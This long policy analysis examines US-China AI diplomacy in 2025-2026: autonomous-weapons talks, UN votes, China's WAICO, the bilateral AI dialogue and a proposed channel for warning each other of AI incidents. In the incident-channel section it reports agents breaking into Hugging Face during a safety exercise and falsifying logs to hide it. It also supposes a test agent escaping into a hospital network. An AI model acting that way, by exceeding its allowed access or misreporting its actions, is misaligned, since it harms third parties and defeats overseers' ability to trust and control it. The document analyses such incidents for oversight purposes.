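In April 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition leaves such a ban with very little to cover. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW's expert group, China gave an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon five basic characteristics:

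- It is lethal.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the circumstances or the target.
- It learns by itself and gains abilities that humans did not expect.

Together, these terms would leave almost every weapon an army would want to buy outside the ban. A drone that hunts tanks on its own but has an off switch would be acceptable. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not recall and that might attack their own troops, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could sign such a ban without giving up any of the drones it paraded in 2025.

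Other military powers also want a narrow scope. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the expert group's description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, because whether a weapon kills depends on how it is used, and the word might exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a different restriction, which would count a weapon only if it could identify a target as well as select and attack it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these seemingly technical disputes to each state's interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

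The experts came closer to agreement on the human role. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and most states accepted it. The phrase allows less supervision of a ship's missile defences than of a drone over a city. American delegates maintained that control and judgment help a state obey the law but are not themselves legal requirements.

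### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's latest five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The expert group had prepared "elements for an instrument", as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls them. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and five years to write them, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

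The conference needed consensus for every decision, including its agenda. On the first day, Russia objected to the terms on which observers such as the European Union and campaign groups could speak, and proceedings stopped before noon. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that campaigners thought Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

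Early on 21 November, the members agreed on a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted that the members had not started treaty negotiations immediately. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, described the result as more delay in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Both assessments seem fair, because the members have agreed to draft an instrument after more than a decade of discussion, but any one of them can still stop it from becoming law.

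Africanews names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of regulation and does not mention China. Since the decision required consensus, China at least did not block it. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". That ambiguity is easy to maintain while others object, because China can tell states that want a treaty that it favours a ban while Washington and Moscow take the blame for preventing a broad one. China benefits in the same way from American opposition to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. If Washington and Moscow dropped their objections, China would have to say openly whether it would accept limits on weapons that can be switched off.

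### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also covers uses such as intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. The summits' texts are voluntary, so a government can endorse one without changing any law or weapon.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
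|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Two months after refusing the Seoul text, China accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. The Seoul text also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, so China may have objected to that wider scope. It may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, because it could get some diplomatic credit for doing so.

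Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France, Japan and Pakistan. The signatories endorsed 20 principles, such as clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also agreed to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", a condition that would have let Beijing or Washington keep almost anything secret. RSIS (2026) notes that this was the first REAIM text without support from either country.

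According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China still sent Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, to the meeting, where he explained his government's idea of "human-centered" military AI. The ministry's department for North America, by contrast, led the 2024 talks with Washington in Geneva. Beijing apparently treats military AI as an arms control subject in multilateral talks, even if it then declines to endorse the resulting text.

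RSIS doubted after A Coruña that the series would continue, but supporters of regulation have since planned a summit in Nairobi for April 2027.

### How the two countries voted

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on these subjects are not binding, but the Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a text the way Russia blocked the CCW's agenda. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn before the full Assembly does.

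| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (Assembly) | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (committee) | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee) | 165, 2, 6 | For | Apparently for |
| Military AI, 2025 (Assembly) | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Apparently for |
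| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (Assembly) | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Probably abstained |

The UN's summaries of the votes on military AI, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* for 2024 and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* for 2025, list only the states that opposed or abstained. China is not listed in either, so each year it either voted in favour or did not vote.

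The United States opposed the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, although the resolution did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion. US delegates said it might start "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In its explanation of the vote, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It did not attend the discussion in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. One subject was the Maven system, which US forces had used earlier that year to help find targets in Iran.

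The Trump administration's dislike of the UN is a weaker explanation for the nuclear vote, because Britain and France also voted against the resolution. It called for human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had all promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they probably did not object to the principle. They may have objected to the General Assembly telling them how to run their most secret military systems, which carry warnings and data as well as launch orders.

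China was not among the nine opponents. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that nuclear-armed states voted against the text or abstained, which suggests that China abstained. If so, neither the US nor China voted for a wider version of what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima a year earlier.

Overall, China's votes since 2025 have been more favorable to regulation and more consistent than those of the United States, which changed its position within a year of a new president taking office. But China has not accepted any new restriction on its own forces in these votes.

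### China's plans for civilian AI

Within the UN, states discuss military and civilian AI separately, and most of China's proposals are about civilian AI. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for human control, risk-based testing and equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and it supports discussing a new international institution under the UN. It also opposes technological monopolies and "exclusive groups", phrases that plainly refer to American policy.

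The action plan that China published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 has 13 points. Some concern safety, including risk assessments and shared standards. Others are promises to help developing countries with computing infrastructure, training and open-source software. At the same conference, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia, Venezuela and Cameroon. China is the only signatory with companies that build frontier models.

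WAICO's published aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". They include no limits on models and no inspections. According to Anadolu's *What to expect from China's global AI conference*, a Chinese blog describes a platform that would match suppliers of AI with countries that need it. So for now WAICO looks more like a development agency than an arms control body.

WAICO is also awkward for China's claim that the UN should take the lead, because it is independent of the UN and based in Shanghai. China says the two are compatible because the WAICO agreement upholds the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

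### Why China likes the UN and Washington does not

Each of the 193 members of the General Assembly has one vote, and most are developing countries. Many of them worry less about runaway AI than about having no AI industry, so China's message suits them. In Shanghai, Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years and called for international cooperation instead of a "solo" by one country. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* ("29-country agreement on a new organisation for international AI cooperation", 2026) reports that he also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI. Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so a country that agrees with Xi on this point also sides with China against those controls.

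American officials therefore see these proposals as more than help for poor countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A government that trains its engineers in China and runs its services on Chinese models may also become more willing to vote with Beijing. At the conference where Xi presented WAICO, Huawei showed a new computing system for large data centres.

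The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to both countries. The same American plan promotes exports of American chips, models and software to keep allies from depending on rivals. In 2023 the United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI, which dozens of countries endorsed but China did not. Both governments use international rules to win customers and partners, but a rule can be useful even if its sponsor proposed it out of self-interest.

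As recently as 2024, the United States and China let each other's AI resolutions pass in the UN General Assembly. In March, the Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among its 123 co-sponsors. In July, it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on closing the gap in access to AI, also by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. But in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The panel can report on the risks of AI but cannot regulate it, and its mandate excludes military uses.

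In the Security Council that September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and said that opposing them would help some major powers try to keep their lead through monopoly. Both positions appear in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) ("Russia secured the UN's adoption of its resolution on AI development").

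However, developing countries do not always vote against the West. In November 2026 another UN committee approved a Russian draft on civilian AI that warned against monopolies. CNews reports 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) counts 47 abstentions. Well under half of the UN's members voted for the draft, even though it promised wider access to the technology.

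### Two governments or all of them

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), told an audience at Tsinghua University that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it first. Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, said at the same event that the two countries should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe.

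A moratorium requires less of governments than a treaty because each can announce it without ratification and end it if the other side cheats. China and the United States already have moratoriums on nuclear test explosions. But seismic stations can detect all but very small nuclear tests from far away, and nobody has an equivalent way to detect a laboratory training a dangerous model. Geiss's proposal would also work only if scientists could define the thresholds before anyone reached them, and if armed forces were willing to tell the scientists how close they were to those thresholds.

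The practical case for starting with two governments is strong. The CCW's expert group met for only ten days in 2025, and a delegate who objected to one phrase could hold up the rest. Two delegations can meet whenever they like and discuss matters that neither would raise in front of 126 others. They may also know more about military AI than the others. When Guterres asked governments for their views on military AI outside autonomous weapons, only 31 replied, compared with 73 in an earlier exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have less developed positions on the wider subject.

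The argument that bilateral talks are faster is weaker than it first appears, since Biden and Xi took more than a year to agree on a single sentence and their officials' AI talks stopped after one day. Multilateral meetings at least run on their own schedules and, unlike bilateral ones, can go ahead when one country stays away, as the June exchange in Geneva did without the United States.

In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) see that exchange as a possible start for a single UN forum to replace the present patchwork, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. States that lose patience could also write a treaty without the holdouts, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither. They might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, although a widely accepted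 ban can make a weapon harder to sell or justify even for countries outside it.

Whether bilateral or multilateral talks are better depends on the danger. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments could do a lot to address loss of control, at least until developers elsewhere catch up. But a US-China agreement on autonomous drones would not bind Israel, Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine or Iran, which all make military drones. A US-China agreement on AI in nuclear command would leave out Russia.

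A US-China agreement on AI would also need acceptance from other countries. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and opened it to all states, China refused to sign and denounced it as a fraud that protected the three powers' nuclear monopoly. India or France could say much the same about an agreement that stopped AI development at a level only the United States and China had reached. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with this objection partly by promising countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. China already offers developing countries training and technology through its AI diplomacy, and the United States would probably have to offer something comparable before many of them accepted limits written by Washington and Beijing.

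## The 2026 dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

In 2026 the United States and China resumed the official AI talks that had stopped after one day in Geneva. By early December they had committed in writing to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They do not appear to have said when the channel will open or who will answer it.

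### Claude Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The same skill can help a bank repair its systems or a thief break into them. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary published the day before the leaders met in Beijing, notes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and predicts that Chinese models will soon reach the same level.

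US treasury secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and urged the banks to prepare. He probably came to lead the talks with China partly because of his responsibility for the financial system and his role in relations with Beijing.

An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos as a sign that managing AI risk had become a global issue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so Chinese banks and ministries could not use Mythos to check their software.

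Mythos was only one reason for the talks. In January, three months before its release, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for the official dialogue to resume, and in February Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Washington's position changed more than Beijing's, since the Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks until that spring.

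Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not say what it would cover. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which seemed to suggest a wider agenda.

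Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the summit's result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed to have made the relationship more stable, but Washington emphasised deals and Beijing emphasised principles. This ambiguity helps leaders announce a dialogue but leaves their officials to agree on an agenda.

### From May to September

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. They took about eighteen weeks to start, and the two governments quarrelled over AI for much of that time. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security and restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, while Washington was considering whether to restrict American companies' use of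 Chinese open-weight models.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes further exchanges of this kind. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Americans argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. Bessent, who was preparing to discuss shared risks with China, raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, worried that this cycle could undermine the dialogue before it began.

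Five people leaked to Reuters that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*). In early September, Chen described the planned meeting as the first official one of Trump's second term devoted solely to AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

The meeting that both governments acknowledged was broader. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about economic and trade matters, with one sentence on AI. It names no AI specialist among the participants. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade,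 AI 'very successful'* (2026).

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, counts the September talks as the first AI dialogue. The two governments seem to agree, since both later called the November session the "next" one. Neither government has publicised any longer discussion between technical specialists alongside the trade talks. The talks did lead to the incident channel. Bessent concentrated on it that weekend, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Trump and Xi approved it five days later.

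### The two accounts of 25 September

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China released its own list of outcomes the next day. The two governments did not issue a joint text, but they described the AI agreement in similar terms. Both accounts include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round of talks around November, and a communication channel for incidents.

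The two governments' announcements differ most clearly in what they call the dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term super intelligence, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China announced a "China-U.S. AI dialogue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

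The name could affect which incidents qualify. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system that far surpasses people at almost everything, whereas Trump uses it for all AI. An American official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could decide that a runaway agent built on today's models did not qualify. The Chinese phrase, "AI-related incidents", plainly covers such an agent. The two governments could avoid the problem by listing examples of incidents and each keeping its own term.

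The governments also differed slightly on the timing of the next meeting. The White House said "by November", which would have allowed a meeting in October, while China said "in November". The Chinese release added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether a warning about an AI-controlled drone malfunctioning near the other side's ships would go through that military line or the new AI channel.

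Since then, American officials have announced several other things orally.

| Item | Where it comes from | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written accounts | A regular schedule and a Chinese lead agency |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts | An opening date, an office at each end and a threshold |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | The Chinese release | A date, and how it relates to the AI channel |
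| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech of 10 November | A date and any agreed text |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks of 20 November | Their content and a timetable |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview of 20 November | A published text and definitions |

The two written AI commitments are confidence-building measures. Neither limits what a government or company may build, and China can accept both without falling further behind.

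### Whether the November round took place

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. That would go beyond September's general exchange of views, because each side would have to describe how it looks for dangerous abilities.

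Trump and Xi met on 19 November and talked about AI, but there is no public sign that officials held a separate round of AI talks. KJZZ reported that the trip led mainly to agreements to keep talking, and the only significant change on AI it mentioned was Trump's promise of guardrails. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November round, though the two presidents could not have covered testing methods in any depth.

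Experts had low expectations for the round. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA beforehand that the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Others would have considered an exchange about recent incidents a good start. Chris McGuire thought September's results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. If no specialists met in November, the dialogue fell short of even these expectations.

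Neither government appears to have announced an AI session for the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's Doral resort near Miami. The two countries extended their trade truce by two months, from 10 November to early January. Bessent handles both trade and AI for Washington, and a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI talks too.

### How a warning would travel

The two governments have not explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The channel would probably need five steps.

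1. A company detects the incident. This can be harder than it sounds. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA recounts. OpenAI's technical report on the attack dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. The victim can therefore know before the developer does.

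2. The company reports to its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, normally within 15 days. That is far too slow for a warning to a foreign government, and the office has no role in diplomacy.

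3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm. An agent that entered a Chinese company's network and did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold gives earlier warnings, but it could produce so many that officials stop reading them carefully.

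4. Officials warn the other government. The message has to say when the incident began, which systems the agent reached, whether it is still running and how to block it. It does not need to include the model's parameters, its training data or the purpose of the test.

5. The other government confirms that it has received the message, passes it to whoever can act on it, and reports back. Without this last step, the sender would not know whether anyone had read the warning.

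The hardest secret to protect is probably the software flaw that the agent used. Telling the other side how to stop the agent may reveal the flaw, and the sender's intelligence service may be using it for espionage. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance not to use a warning to attack the sender, though neither could easily check that the other had kept the promise.

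Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The five steps fit accidents much better than attacks. No government is likely to use the channel to announce an attack it has ordered, but it could share what it knows about terrorists or criminals. Sisson thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should be reported quickly to both leaders, so the channel would also need a rule for when officials must alert them immediately.

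### An AI agent in a hospital

Chan's example of an incident worth reporting is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a network it believes is closed, but a configuration error has left a route to the internet. The agent breaks into a hospital in Chengdu and disables the system that holds patients' records and laboratory results. Doctors turn ambulances away and postpone operations.

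Without a channel, Chinese investigators who saw an attack from American servers on a Chinese hospital would have little reason to think it was an accident. If it happened during a dispute over Taiwan, they might suspect a rehearsal for war. Beijing might retaliate against an American target before the company had finished reading its logs.

With a working channel, the company would stop the test and call a duty officer in Washington within an hour. The officer would conclude that the incident met the threshold because it affected a hospital, and would send Beijing the agent's network addresses and instructions for shutting it out. Chinese officials could block those addresses and help the hospital restore its records from backups. The United States would also tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and promise a fuller account within a few days.

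Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this. A warning sent before the hospital had traced the attack would be more convincing than an explanation given after Beijing complained, because a real attacker would have no reason to identify itself. The company's lawyers would want to delay, since an early admission could expose the company to lawsuits. The American rules would therefore have to require the company to report before it was sure it was at fault.

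The reverse case is harder. Suppose someone in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, builds an agent with it and uses the agent to disable a hospital in Ohio. The Chinese developer would have no logs of the attack and might learn about it from the news, so Beijing could not have warned Washington in time. The channel would still let the Americans ask for technical help with the model, and let the Chinese say that they were not involved. But the 2015 cyber agreement also had a hotline for requests for help, and the hotline did not keep the cyber talks going once relations worsened.

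International help after an accident is possible, at least between companies. Xiao points out that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. The defenders could use it without asking Beijing for permission. A channel between governments would be most useful when private defenders could not tell on their own whether an attack was deliberate.

### The Moscow hotline and the Chinese lines

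Some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which carried text rather than voice. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, because written text left less room for misunderstanding. The line opened on 30 August, about ten weeks later.

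A technical annex to the 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. The two sides encrypted messages with commercially available machines, so neither had to show the other its own ciphers. Operators sent test messages every hour to check the line. Washington and Beijing have published no such annex for the AI channel, although the tests and the shared equipment would be easy to copy.

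The Moscow line was meant for use "in time of emergency", with no more detailed threshold. That was enough because the line connected national leaders, who could decide what counted as an emergency. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain the movements of American warships to the Soviet leadership. An AI channel would connect officials who have less freedom to decide, and who might hesitate to admit their own country's mistake unless a rule required them to.

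A closer precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on accidents with nuclear weapons. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They agreed on which accidents to report eight years after they had set up their hotline. The United States and China could also open a channel first and refine the threshold for reporting later, but AI incidents are already so frequent that an eight-year wait would be unattractive.

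The record of American calls to Beijing is worse. The two countries have had a line for their leaders since 1998 and agreed in 2008 to set up another for their defence ministries. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in empty rooms. During the balloon incident of 2023, Kimmel recalls, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his counterpart on the defence line and got no answer. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation by shooting the balloon down.

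Kimmel thinks this may show what would happen to an AI hotline in a political crisis. But the two cases may differ. Austin was calling about a Chinese balloon, so answering would have meant facing an accusation. An American warning that an agent was loose in a Chinese hospital would give Beijing information it needed, so Chinese officials would have a strong reason to answer. They would have less reason if Washington called to ask whether a Chinese agent was behind the outage in Ohio.

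The United States has no record of using an AI channel either, and it might also stay silent. An administration that wanted to protect an American company, or to hide how badly its safeguards had failed, could decide that an incident fell below the threshold. Both sides would trust the channel more easily if they first practised on minor incidents. AI Safety in China reports that Xiao had proposed joint or parallel exercises before the Beijing summit, which could also show whether anyone answers at night.

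### Obstacles in Washington

Trump's position on AI controls has been unclear. When Xi called for human control of AI at the White House in September, Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Two months later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. KJZZ described this as a new step for a president who had insisted that regulation would slow American companies and help China.

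Trump could approve the incident channel in September and still reject guardrails, because the channel would not limit any AI model. But the channel depends on companies reporting their accidents, and they are least likely to do so voluntarily when an accident is embarrassing. To make it work, his administration would probably have to impose at least one rule on American AI companies, requiring them to report accidents. Trump could present this as national security rather than regulation, since Washington would also learn about dangers to American hospitals from the reports.

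Responsibility is also divided within the US government. Bessent leads the talks from the Treasury, but the federal centre that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. According to KJZZ, Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Bessent played down the split after Shenzhen, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", The Straits Times reported. That commitment gives officials little guidance when the instructions change, and Bessent still needs Lutnick's specialists for any discussion of testing methods with China.

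Other departments would also have a say. Intelligence agencies would want to review any warning that revealed a software flaw. The White House's cyber director would be an obvious choice to coordinate the response, but Trump replaced the director in the autumn after a series of technology outages.

Bessent has direct access to Trump, an advantage over the diplomats who went to Geneva in 2024. But he and He Lifeng also bargain over tariffs in the same meetings. Kimmel argues that disputes over export controls should stay in the economic talks, away from AI safety. That is difficult when the AI talks are part of the economic talks. In September Xiao advised both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a round of talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips.

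### Obstacles in Beijing

Xiao writes that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement but has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, so many of the proposed topics come from the United States. The criticism is notable because Xiao is at a Beijing institution with close ties to China's foreign policy establishment. Beijing may, however, have given Washington an agenda in private.

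By asking for nothing, Beijing can join the talks without appearing to fail, and it can wait to see what the Americans offer on chips. But this leaves China responding to American proposals, which makes the suspicion of a trap worse. Before the September meeting, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). In that climate, a Chinese official who proposed sharing incident reports would risk looking naive.

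Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes terms that Beijing might accept, in an article that AI Safety in China summarises. She supports exchanges on incident reporting, testing, early warning and crisis communication if they are reciprocal. China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. An incident channel could meet this condition fairly easily if both sides set the reporting threshold together and had to report the same things. American companies might even report more often at first, if their agents remain more capable.

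It is also unclear who leads for China. The foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May, but He Lifeng, who runs economic policy, handled the September meeting. After the Beijing summit, the ministry described two channels with Washington, one for diplomacy and one for the economy and trade, and AI could belong to either. The ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, its North America department led in Geneva, and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the companies.

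Beijing's choice would suggest how it sees the subject. He Lifeng can bargain over chips and tariffs, so China might seek concessions on those in return for its own on AI safety. Arms control diplomats have experience with notifications and definitions but less influence over companies. Cyber officials could act fastest in an emergency, although Washington accuses the Chinese state of hacking and might hesitate to tell them about a software flaw. Beijing could also have a senior political official lead the dialogue and technical staff run the channel, as long as the Americans knew whom to call.

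Both countries also have what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about advanced AI but only governments can handle a national crisis. She thinks starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies may be more practical than building a full crisis mechanism at once. The two governments could exchange names and telephone numbers before they agree on who leads the dialogue or what to call the technology.

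## Chip export controls and what each side thinks it would lose

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads Washington's AI talks with China, and his department also helps decide how much computing power China can get. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese officials protested about such export controls in Geneva in 2024, and McGuire writes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI.

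### Four years of controls

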